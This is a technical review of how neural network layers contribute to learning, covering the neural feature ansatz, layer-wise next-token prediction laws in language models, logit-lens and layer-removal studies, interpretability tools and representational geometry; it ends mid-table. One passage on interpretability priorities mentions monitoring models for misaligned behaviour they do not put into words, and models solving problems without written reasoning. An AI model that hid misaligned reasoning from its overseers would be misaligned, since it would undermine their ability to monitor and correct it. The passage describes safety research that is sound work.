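The spring model describes these networks only qualitatively. The researchers chose its friction and noise so its curves would look like the networks', and the theory has no formula for calculating friction from a network's architecture. In one comparison, three networks all used ReLU and differed only in learning rate, batch size and dropout. The spring chains matched to them still differed in friction as well as noise, so friction can't represent the activation function alone.

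Most of the networks were small. Larger training sets tended to give wavy curves, neither concave nor convex. The theory assumes that the inner layers are alike, so Shi and colleagues expect networks with several kinds of layers to need new measures and mechanical models.

### The neural feature ansatz

Load curves show how much each layer contributes, but not which features of its input it uses. In Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, the answer is a rule called the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution). For layer l, it is

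W_lᵀW_l ∝ average over training examples of ∇f_l(h) ∇f_l(h)ᵀ

where h is the input to the layer, f_l is the part of the network from that layer to the output, and ∇f_l is the gradient of the output with respect to h. Both sides are matrices that assign a number to every direction v. On the left, the number is ‖W_l v‖², which measures how strongly the layer amplifies v. On the right, it is the average of (∇f_l·v)², which measures how much the output changes when h moves along v. According to the ansatz, each layer amplifies the directions that most affect the output.

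For the first layer, h is the network's input, so a researcher could estimate the right-hand side without access to the hidden layers, by making small changes to the input and measuring how the output changes. To the extent that the ansatz holds, this exterior measurement predicts the first layer's weights, up to a rotation of the layer's output and an overall scale.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. After training, the median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85. They started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the starting weights before making the comparison, because weights trained from an ordinary initialization would contain more random structure unrelated to the task. In networks that classified photographs of faces, the correlation for the first layer was 0.970 for neckties and 0.998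 for smiling.

The method also revealed that a network trained to detect lipstick was using the wrong feature. The network was right on 90.79% of test images, but both matrices gave more weight to the eyes than to the lips. When the researchers replaced the lips in every test image with one person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.66 points. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance.

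Balance explains why the ansatz can hold exactly in linear networks, but only if one side is raised to a power. In the four-layer example, one direction had a total gain of 16 and another had 81. The first layer amplifies them by 2 and 3, so the left-hand side assigns them 4 and 9. The right-hand side assigns them 16² = 256 and 81² = 6,561, which are not in the same proportion. Their fourth roots, however, are 4 and 9. Tansley and colleagues prove that in a balanced linear network with L layers, the first-layer version of the rule holds at every moment of gradient flow with an exponent of 1/L. With weight decay, unbalanced networks approach the same result. In one experiment with five linear layers, the cosine similarity between the two matrices rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterwards. (A value of 1 means exactly proportional.)

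In nonlinear networks the match is usually close but not exact. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that the cosine similarity is typically high but below 1, and that it depends on the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure. Simon and colleagues call the rule heuristic and inexact, but say it often predicts the most strongly amplified directions very accurately.

### Exceptions and alternatives

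Tansley and colleagues give a simple counterexample. Suppose the correct output is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), and the inputs are spread evenly over positive and negative values. A network with two hidden neurons, one for each input, can compute this exactly. Its first layer then amplifies all directions equally. But the output is more sensitive along the direction (1, 1), where both inputs rise together, than along (1, −1). On the right-hand side, these directions have the values 3/4 and 1/4, which remain unequal when raised to any positive power.

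Adding a third neuron that responds to x₁ + x₂ makes the ansatz hold exactly, even though that neuron has no effect on the output. Tansley and colleagues also show that a function can have the same average gradient matrix as the target and still fit it badly. For example, adding a large constant to every output leaves all the gradients unchanged. They conclude that the ansatz has no obvious implication for generalization.

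Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the guess with a formula that they can prove. When training with weight decay λ has converged, the total gradient for a layer's weights is zero:

λW + (1/n) Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0

Here hᵢ is the layer's input for example i, and gᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output. Multiplying by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

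WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ (Wᵀgᵢ)hᵢᵀ

where Wᵀgᵢ is the gradient with respect to the layer's input. This formula needs no adjustable exponent. In five-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it generally matched the final weights better than the ansatz did. However, it requires weight decay, and for most of training it matches poorly, so it describes where the weights end up and not how they get there.

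The two rules usually agree, but Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a data set on which they do not. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every example is the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the output is sensitive only to x₁ and x₂, so the average gradient mostly reflects those two inputs. But the network must also learn the much larger x₃x₄ term from a few rare examples, and it puts most of its weight on x₃ and x₄. After training, the average gradient matrix had a cosine similarity below 0.068 with WᵀW, compared with 0.994 for the new formula. Few real data sets are this unbalanced, but the example shows that whether the ansatz holds depends on the data as well as on the training rule.

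Both formulas have been useful outside neural networks. A kernel method that reweights its inputs using the ansatz averaged 85.10% accuracy on 120 tabular data sets, compared with 83.71% without reweighting. A version based on the new formula averaged 85.22%. These results support the idea of amplifying influential directions, but they do not show that either formula is better.

In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) trace the correlation to gradient descent. They show that the correlation is equivalent to an alignment between a layer's weights and the gradients at its output, and prove that this alignment arises in certain high-dimensional settings.

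Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, tests a weaker version of the ansatz, which requires the two matrices to share their main directions but not to assign them related strengths. Nyström derives an exact formula that splits the mismatch inside a layer into four sources: imbalance between neighbouring layers (which is zero in a balanced linear network), mismatch passed back from later layers, variation in the gradients between examples, and the nonlinearity.

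In Nyström's experiments, the error fell by a factor of about 1,000, but the part of the mismatch that comes directly from the nonlinearity did not fall by a similar amount. In the middle layers of deeper networks, the total mismatch was small mainly because the contributions from imbalance and later layers cancelled each other. This cancellation appeared at every depth and width tested and on two regression benchmarks. A layer can therefore come close to satisfying the ansatz even when it and its neighbour are far from balanced.

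## What the layers of language models do

In the language model BERT, He and Su did not find their law of equi-separation, under which each layer separates the classes at a constant rate. A year later, they reported a similar pattern in about 20 other language models, using a different measure of what each layer contributes.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer has a representation for every token in the text and updates all of them at each layer, in two steps. The first step, attention, lets each token's representation take in information from the tokens before it. The second, a small fully connected network called an MLP, works on each representation separately. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, write the two steps as

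a = Attention(norm(h)), h′ = h + a

m = MLP(norm(h′)), h⁺ = h′ + m

where h is the representation that enters the layer, h⁺ is the one that leaves it, and norm rescales a representation to a standard size. Each step adds its result to the representation, as in a residual network. After the last layer, a matrix turns the latest token's representation into a score for every token that could come next.

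### A constant factor per layer

Every token has a number that marks its place in the model's vocabulary. He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, used these numbers to measure how far each layer has got with the prediction. They ran text through a model, recorded the representation of every token at one layer, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the number of the next token. Their measure, the prediction residual, is the share of the variance that the regression leaves unexplained:

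PR = Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x is the number of the actual next token, x̂ is the regression's prediction and x̄ is the average of all the x. A PR of 1 means that the regression does no better than guessing the average every time, and a PR of 0 means that it is always exactly right. Repeating this at every layer l, they found that, approximately,

PR_l ≈ ρ^(l−1) × PR₁

for some ρ between 0 and 1. They call this the law of equi-learning.

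The models ranged in size from 117 million parameters (GPT-1) to 14 billion, and included versions of Llama, Mistral and phi. Two of the families, RWKV and Mamba, are not transformers. He and Su give the correlations between log PR and the layer number as −0.983 to −0.997 in one place and −0.988 to −0.999 in another. Further training to follow instructions made little difference.

The pattern develops during training, as in the image classifiers. In Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, it appeared after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps, and ρ then kept falling. Larger models in a family had a lower PR at both the first and last layers, but each of their layers made a smaller relative improvement. He and Su also used the representations to predict other tokens in the text. The fit improved with depth for the next token and the one after it, and got worse for the current token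 and the one before.

Three older models did not follow the law. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in missing words, using the text on both sides. They showed no pattern when the regression predicted the next token, and a noisy one when it predicted the missing word. T5, which learns to fill in missing stretches of text, did not follow the law on either task. He and Su suggest that these results may support next-token prediction as the better way to train, but the results are limited evidence for this because the measure was designed for models that predict the next token.

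### What a fit to token numbers shows

Vocabulary numbers are labels, so arithmetic on them has no clear meaning. If the next token is equally likely to be token 100 or token 900, the regression's best guess is 500, which may be a word that can't come next. Even a model with exactly the right probabilities would leave part of the variance unexplained. Renumbering the vocabulary would change the PR without changing the model's predictions or loss.

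The token numbers aren't completely arbitrary, though. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token, so common pieces tend to get lower numbers than rare ones. The regression may therefore partly measure how well a layer predicts whether the next token is common or rare. When He and Su shuffled the numbers in four models, the PR still fell with depth, but the law was no longer very clear. Some decline is unsurprising, because a few very common tokens make up much of any text, and the regression can roughly learn their new numbers.

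The decline can also be small. For GPT-1, ρ is about 0.993. Its 12 layers allow 11 steps, and 0.993¹¹ is about 0.926, so the PR is only about 7% lower at the last layer than at the first. Over this range, a decline by a constant factor is hard to distinguish from a decline by a constant amount. Starting from 100, the first would leave 95.87 at layer 7, and the second would leave 95.94. GPT-1 therefore shows a steady decline, but hardly shows that the decline is geometric. He and Su also write that a model reaches half of its overall capability in predicting the next token precisely at the middle layer. In GPT-1, this means that half of the 7% drop in PR has occurred by then, and PR is the error of a regression that the model itself does not perform.

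Overfitting is another concern, since He and Su measure the error on the same tokens they use for the fit. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, they used 100 passages of at most 512 tokens, which gives at most 51,100 predictions. The regression has about 5,120 coefficients, one for each number in the model's representations, so it would explain around 10% of the variance even if the labels were random. This affects every layer and may not create the slope, but it makes the absolute values hard to interpret.

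The choice of text matters more. He and Su tried eight collections of text and, unless they state otherwise, used the one that gave the strongest correlation for each model. The published correlations are therefore the best of several attempts, like those for the law of equi-separation. On one of the rejected collections, RedPajama, the PR of four models fell with depth but did not clearly follow the law. The best collection was OSCAR for Llama 1, peS2o for Llama 2 and BookCorpus for Llama 3. He and Su interpret this as a sign that models trained on better data need better text to reveal the law, but the best collection could also change from model to model because the correlations are noisy. GPT-1 provides stronger evidence for the law, because it also followed the law on medical, legal and political texts, with correlations of −0.990 or stronger.

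He and Su also measured separation fuzziness in language models, treating each possible next token as a class. It generally fell with depth but did not follow a clear law. They think this may be because there are more tokens than dimensions, and because the same context can come before different tokens. The two laws describe different quantities, so the second does not extend the first to language models, even though they look alike on a graph.

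### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, avoids vocabulary numbers. It applies the model's own final matrix W to an earlier layer:

scores at layer l = W · norm(h_l)

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers did nothing. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, applied the lens to the 12-layer version of GPT-2. Early layers gave plausible but wrong tokens, the right token typically appeared around the middle, and later layers made it more probable. When answering a question from several documents, the model needed many more layers to settle on the answer if the relevant document was in the middle than if it was first or last.

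Hu and colleagues looked for the point where a model stops computing new things and starts refining what it has. They studied Qwen2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers and located this point in three ways. First, they looked for where the cosine between a layer's addition and the existing representation changes from negative, which means that the layer is erasing something, to positive, which means that it is strengthening something. The other two methods use the logit lens to find where the distance from the final probabilities falls below half its maximum, and where the five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 30%. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a share of the total depth.

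| Parameters | Layers | Additions start to strengthen | Distance from final prediction halves | Top five tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Neither larger models nor models trained to reason at length used a greater share of their layers before the change, and harder problems made little difference to that share. Hu and colleagues conclude that language models underuse their depth, and that the later layers make only minor refinements.

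The last column fits this conclusion poorly. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the most likely tokens hardly resemble the final ones until 95% of the way through, so by this measure much of the prediction forms in the last few layers. The lens measurements can also be unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For one small reasoning model, the halving point was 7% of the way through on GSM8K but 75% and 89% on two other sets of questions.

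A layer may hold information in a form that the final matrix can't read, so a poor prediction from the lens doesn't mean that the information is missing. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama 3 the German words for one to seven. The middle layers decoded mostly to English tokens, and the correct German words emerged only in later layers. The lens would count a middle layer's answer as wrong even if the layer had found the right number in English. The PR might also rate that layer poorly, because the English and German words have unrelated vocabulary numbers.

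Layers also do some computation that helps predict tokens after the next one. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's representations. The text was easiest to reconstruct from punctuation and words like "the", which suggests that models use these tokens to store context. Deleting punctuation and common function words from the questions in a general knowledge test lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 43.0% to 35.1%.

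### Removing and reordering layers

A more direct way to find out what a layer does is to run the model without it. Hu and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in their Qwen models during the first part of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had much less effect than skipping one in the first half. The test itself causes part of this difference, because a skipped layer can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, and a late layer has few layers above it.

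Other researchers have removed whole groups of layers. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) reviews several such studies, including one by Gromov and colleagues in which some models tolerated losing up to half of their deeper layers. The review also describes a partial explanation. Transformers rescale the input to each layer, so the size of what a layer adds doesn't grow with the size of the representation. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. After 4 layers the representation has length 2, so the next addition is half as long as the representation. After 64 layers it has length 8, and the next addition is an eighth as long. Deeper layers therefore change the representation less relative to its length, even though every layer adds a vector of the same length.

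But the layers a model can do without are sometimes earlier ones. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) introduced a method for choosing layers to skip in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The method mostly picked layers from the first 40% to 60% of the network. With eight non-adjacent layers skipped, the model kept 94% of its original score on the math test GSM8K and 60% on a programming test. When the method was allowed to pick adjacent layers, the model kept only 40% and 8%. The damage from skipping a layer therefore depends on which other layers are skipped, so no layer has a fixed contribution that we could measure separately.

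*Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) built custom paths through pretrained models by skipping some layers and repeating others. The paths almost never skipped the earliest layers. The skipped layers were concentrated in the middle of smaller models, but spread across the middle and late layers of larger ones.

Which layers matter also depends on the task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from several families of models. Shallow layers mattered most for retrieving information and for the probability that the model gave to the correct text, while the middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and for generating text. A researcher who judged the models only by their loss could easily conclude that the deep layers were unnecessary.

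Removing a layer tests whether the model needs it, while swapping two layers keeps both and tests whether one builds on the other's result. If one layer adds 3 to a number and the next adds 2, their order makes no difference, but removing either changes the answer. If the second layer doubles the number instead, a starting value of 1 becomes 8 in the original order and 5 in the reverse. *No Free Swap* (2026) accordingly describes the redundancy of transformer layers as dependent on the test used.

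### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a set of representations varies locally. Points along a curved wire in a room have three coordinates each but an intrinsic dimension of 1. Razzhigaev and colleagues include a standard estimate of it in their toolkit. For each representation, the estimate uses the ratio r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the distance to the nearest other representation and r₂ is the distance to the second nearest.

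The estimate works because volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. If the points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball whose radius is r₂. A ball with a radius x times smaller has a volume x^d times smaller, so the share of points with a ratio above x is

1/x^d

The median ratio is 2 for points on a line, 1.41 on a plane, and 1.07 in ten dimensions. A researcher can therefore estimate the dimension d from the observed ratios, and repeat this at every layer to see how d changes with depth.

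Such a profile has no fixed relationship to the PR. A layer could reduce a thousand directions to ten and keep the one that predicts the next token's number. The intrinsic dimension would then fall a hundredfold while the PR stayed the same. Whether the dimension changes equally across layers is therefore not evidence for or against the law of equi-learning.

### Equal steps and unequal layers

Most of these results are compatible, because the PR measures what a linear fit can extract after each layer, while removal measures how much the rest of the network depends on the layer. If an early layer identifies the language of the text, this may only slightly improve the prediction of the next token's number, but the later layers may be useless without that information. That could be why the custom paths almost always kept the earliest layers. Conversely, if ten layers each make a small, similar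 correction to the prediction, the PR may fall steadily across all ten, even though removing one of them does the model little harm.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* attributes part of the loss to many layers averaging out one another's errors, and distinguishes this from two other ways of using depth. In one, which the paper calls compositional assembly, layers build increasingly abstract features from the results of earlier layers. In the other, layers move the representation along a smooth path in small steps. We can't tell from a straight line in a plot of log PR which of the three is happening. Removing and swapping layers can help, because a missing or misplaced layer should harm a network that assembles features step by step far more than one that averages.

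He and Su's interpretation, that every layer should count as equally important in forming features, is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. It challenges the view that specific layers have specific functions. But Meng and colleagues, cited in *Write Back the Δ*, traced the recall of facts to MLPs in the middle layers and changed what a model recalled by editing just one of them. Equal drops in PR can't rule out this kind of specialization, because PR, like separation fuzziness, is an average.

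### From geometry to computation

PR, logit-lens distance and intrinsic dimension summarize the representations after each layer, while mechanistic interpretability aims to recover the computation itself. For example, after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 ends the next line with "rabbit". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the model already represents this rhyme at the line break, several words before writing it. A regression on the next token's number would miss this, because the next token is only the first word of the new line.

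Their method uses two networks. The verbalizer turns a representation from a chosen layer into text, and the reconstructor predicts the representation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the representations. This measure is 1 minus He and Su's statistic, applied to the whole representation instead of to a single number.

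To check whether the rhyme plan affected the output, the researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into representations, and added the difference between them to the model's own representation at the line break. When they added it strongly enough, the rhyme changed about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

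The explanations can also be false. For a text about a dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false claims usually fit the text's theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. They therefore use the method to suggest hypotheses and test those hypotheses in other ways.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now gives this kind of work priority. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is turning out to be tractable. The team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to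 18 months, including monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Difficulty is one reason for the change. Lindsey also argues that a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their steps. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. If that happens, developers need some way to study a model's internals soon, even if it is incomplete.

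The amount of computation needed depends heavily on what a researcher wants to know. He and Su measured their models on a single machine with two graphics processors, using at most 3,000 sentences per collection and one regression per layer. A verbalizer is as large as the model it describes, and the reconstructor is a copy of the model up to the chosen layer. If every layer of a 64-layer model needed its own pair, the pairs would together be as large as about 96 copies of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduce the computation by choosing one layer, in the middle or later part of the network, but their explanations cover only what that layer represents. Explaining how one layer's representation turns into the next would take further work.

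The Jacobian lens reads concepts from a language model's intermediate layers with relatively little compute, using one matrix per layer. It averages the model's derivatives over many tokens, some of which add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar representations, fits a matrix to each group, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. In their tests, it was more reliable than the original at finding the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning, although they present this as preliminary work.

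The parts may also be easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses results from the company Goodfire on models that divide their neurons into specialized groups. Removing the weakest 92% of the neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, and most neurons seemed to have a single role. testingthewaters expects at least some of this to carry over to the leading laboratories' models, but outsiders can't check because those models' architectures are secret. A list of what each neuron does would still leave out how the neurons interact, which Anthropic's team also originally set out to explain.

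## Whether behaviour determines the interior

A network's outputs rarely determine how its layers produce them, so there is reason to list what every neuron does. Two networks can give the same output for every possible input while their hidden layers represent those inputs quite differently. But training may never produce most of the interiors that fit a given behaviour, so it also matters which ones trained networks have.

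### One function, many hidden layers

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study a linear network with two layers of weights. The first matrix, W₁, turns the input x into the hidden representation W₁x, and the second, W₂, turns that into the output. Take any invertible matrix Q and make the replacements

W₁ → QW₁, W₂ → W₂Q⁻¹

Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. No test of the outputs on training data or any other data can detect the change.

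Suppose the network has two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both weight matrices are the identity, so its output equals its input. Let Q be diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first hidden neuron by 10 and the second by 0.1. Researchers often summarize a hidden layer by its similarity matrix, which contains the dot product of every pair of representations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | diag(1, 1) | diag(10, 0.1) |
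| W₂ | diag(1, 1) | diag(0.1, 10) |
| Whole network, W₂W₁ | diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 1) |
| Similarity matrix | diag(1, 1) | diag(100, 0.01) |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 200.02 |

Someone who saw only the second hidden layer might conclude that the first input matters far more than the second, although the network treats them alike. Conversely, if we keep W₁ and change W₂ so that it swaps its two entries, the hidden layer stays the same but every output is wrong.

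For networks whose hidden layer isn't too narrow, Braun and colleagues describe all the weights that fit the training data as well as possible. They define four classes of these weights by what else the weights minimize, measuring size as a sum of squares.

| Class of solution | What it also minimizes | Do the data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | Size of W₂W₁ | No |
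| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden representations plus size of W₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Yes |

A representation is task-specific if the training data fully determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix also depends on which weights we pick. The first two classes of solution allow almost any hidden representation. In one task, the network had to learn the positions of items in a hierarchy, and one perfect solution has hidden representations that form an elephant when plotted as points. In the minimum representation-norm class, items that are close in the hierarchy always have similar representations. In the minimum weight-norm class, the similarities reflect both the hierarchy and the inputs.

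Even a task-specific representation does not determine what each neuron responds to, because rotating the hidden layer changes the neurons' responses but preserves all the dot products between activation vectors.

### Why weight noise is different

Trained networks and brains often have representations that follow the structure of the task, which is puzzling if behaviour constrains the hidden layer so little. Braun and colleagues look for a factor that could produce such representations.

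Good performance on new data does not determine a network's hidden layer. Test error depends only on W₂W₁, so it is the same for both networks in the example. More generally, the solutions with the lowest error on a second data set provably include task-agnostic ones. Robustness to input noise does not determine the hidden layer either. If we add a small error to x, both networks pass it on unchanged. Input noise favours a small W₂W₁, which is the least-squares class, but does not constrain the hidden layer.

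Noise in the weights has a different effect. Suppose each of the eight weights gets an independent random error of typical size 0.01 (variance 0.0001). In this example the average squared output error is approximately the variance times the sum of squared weights, which is 0.0004 for the first network and 0.02 for the second. The second network's error is larger because the next layer multiplies a hidden neuron's tiny value by 10, so an error of 0.01 in the incoming weight becomes 0.1 in the output.

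A direction that Q stretches by a factor q adds q² + 1/q² to the sum of squared weights. This is smallest when q is 1, so the networks least affected by weight noise can differ only by rotations, which preserve the similarity matrix. In the general theorem, the networks least affected by weight noise are those in the minimum representation-norm class, if the noise in each layer is scaled appropriately. That class is the same as the minimum weight-norm class when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

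Weight decay also penalizes the sum of squared weights, so ordinary training may favour task-specific representations without any noise. The initial weights can have the same effect. In a linear network, gradient flow preserves the balance between neighbouring layers, so training from weights near zero could never reach the second network in the example. Behaviour and the training rule together can determine most of the hidden layer, though behaviour alone doesn't determine it.

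To find out whether this holds beyond linear networks, Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST. They could reshape one network's hidden representations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any training image. This is a looser condition than keeping every output the same, since the scores behind the labels could move. They also made four changes that do preserve the outputs exactly:

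- rescaling a neuron's incoming weights and undoing this in its outgoing weights
- duplicating neurons and halving their outgoing weights
- adding neurons with no outgoing connections
- changing the incoming weights along directions in which the training images never vary

None of these changes raised the test error when there was no noise. Input noise hurt only the networks with the last change, because it adds variation along exactly those directions. Weight noise hurt the other three kinds more than the original networks, although duplication did less damage because the copies' errors partly averaged out. The simulations show that a nonlinear network's representation can also change without raising its test error, and that such changes can make the network more sensitive to noise. They don't show that weight noise selects a unique representation in a nonlinear network, since nobody has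 a full description of a ReLU network's equivalent solutions.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

These examples are deliberate constructions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that people and algorithms found without trying to make the hidden layers differ. The first group comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture is the output of a small network, which takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns a colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated the weights of the parents' networks and sometimes added neurons and connections.

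The interior is unusually easy to inspect in this setting, because one picture shows the network's output for every input in its domain, and each hidden neuron's activity can be drawn the same way.

Kumar and colleagues took three evolved networks that produce images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They converted each network to ordinary layers without changing its computation, then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent to match the image pixel by pixel. The evolved and trained skull networks produce images that look the same. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network contains a patchwork of irregular patterns that become symmetric only at the output.

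Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved networks, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth, close one eye or swing the apple's stem, usually leaving the rest intact. In the trained networks, the same kind of change distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning. They chose the paper's examples to show both kinds of network at their best, and published the complete set. The comparison still relies on people judging which changes are meaningful.

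They call the trained interior a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network handle the same regularity, such as the two sides of a face, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which uses one mechanism for each regularity and keeps independent features separate.

Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery matters. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later generations could build on the symmetry. The theorem about weight noise suggests another possible reason. Evolution changes weights at every generation, so a picture that small mutations ruin will have few attractive descendants. The evolutionary algorithm alone is probably not responsible, because in earlier work it produced more bloated networks when it had to reach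 a fixed target picture without human guidance.

### From one picture to a language model

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that conventional training gives large models fractured representations too, and that this harms generalization, creativity and later learning, especially on topics with little training data. Some of their evidence is behavioural. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got a similar sum about chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 made no such mistake, which they say could mean either that its arithmetic had become unified or that more training had covered the gaps.

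By their own argument, a model's outputs can't show how it computes them. A wrong sum about geese might come from a separate procedure for animals, or from one shared procedure that received the wrong numbers. They also cite several studies of the interior, which are better evidence. One found that a model trained on moves in the board game Othello relied on many narrow rules, and another found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics.

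The researchers tested whether the trained network might be well organized along directions that don't coincide with single neurons. Redrawing the hidden layers along their principal directions made them look only slightly more orderly, and varying weights along random directions still gave meaningless distortions. The researchers also tested whether the fracturing came from the unusual functions, such as sine waves, that Picbreeder networks mix, and found that networks with only ReLU neurons were fractured as well.

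It is less clear how well a network that draws one picture represents a language model. Kumar and colleagues argue that the picture is the network's whole behaviour, just as a language model's whole behaviour is its responses to all possible prompts. But a network trained on a single skull gets no lower loss from learning a general rule about symmetry than from copying each side separately. A language model encounters the same regularity in many contexts and has to predict text it hasn't seen, so a shared mechanism can lower its loss. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might unify the representation, and leave the experiment to future work. The comparison shows that a network with perfect output can have a disorganized interior, but not how often this happens in large models.

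One direct test on large models found reused representations where the hypothesis would predict fractured ones. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) examined whether coding models represent what a program computes separately from the programming language. The researchers used prompts in other languages to measure how the internal state changed when the requested function changed, then added this difference to the state for the target language. The models then generally wrote the new function in the target language. The researchers could also add separate edits for the function and the language to a prompt that specified neither.

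The tests covered four tasks in ten languages. Christensen and colleagues chose tasks that the models could already solve, and picked three of the four main models because those three did best in a screening of 26. The results show that large models can have unified mechanisms for familiar programs, but they provide little evidence about the frontiers of knowledge, where Kumar and colleagues expect the most fracture.

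The same paper compares two small transformers with equal loss on artificial data, in which "languages" express shared "functions" with different symbols. The model that could attend only to the last eight tokens passed the combined test in 99% of trials, while the one that could attend to everything passed in 9%. The low score doesn't necessarily mean that the second model was fractured, because its own unedited state was enough for only 8% of trials after the researchers hid the description of the task. It probably kept the information somewhere else.

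### Training towards a more orderly interior

Gradient descent can also reach more orderly solutions to the picture task. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) replaced human judgement with a score. They changed each nonzero weight slightly and used a vision-language model to judge whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it did.

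When Do and colleagues kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained the remaining weights, some hidden patterns became symmetric. They also took ordinary trained networks and repeatedly removed neurons that resembled others in the same layer, retraining after each round. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343 and became visibly more regular. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero, so sparsity alone was not enough. The score also peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell quickly when they added or removed layers.

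In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the skull comparison, changed the training objective instead. A second network compresses and reconstructs the first network's hidden activity, and the new objective penalises the first network when the reconstruction is poor. Some butterfly networks trained this way had much more regular interiors, but the result depended on the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately.

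They also tested whether the penalty shortens the long delay before generalization in grokking. Small transformers learned division modulo 97 from half of the 9,312 possible problems. The table compares training with the most effective version of the penalty, which acts on attention, to training without a penalty.

| Training | Median steps to 99% accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| No penalty, no weight decay | 1,255,000 |
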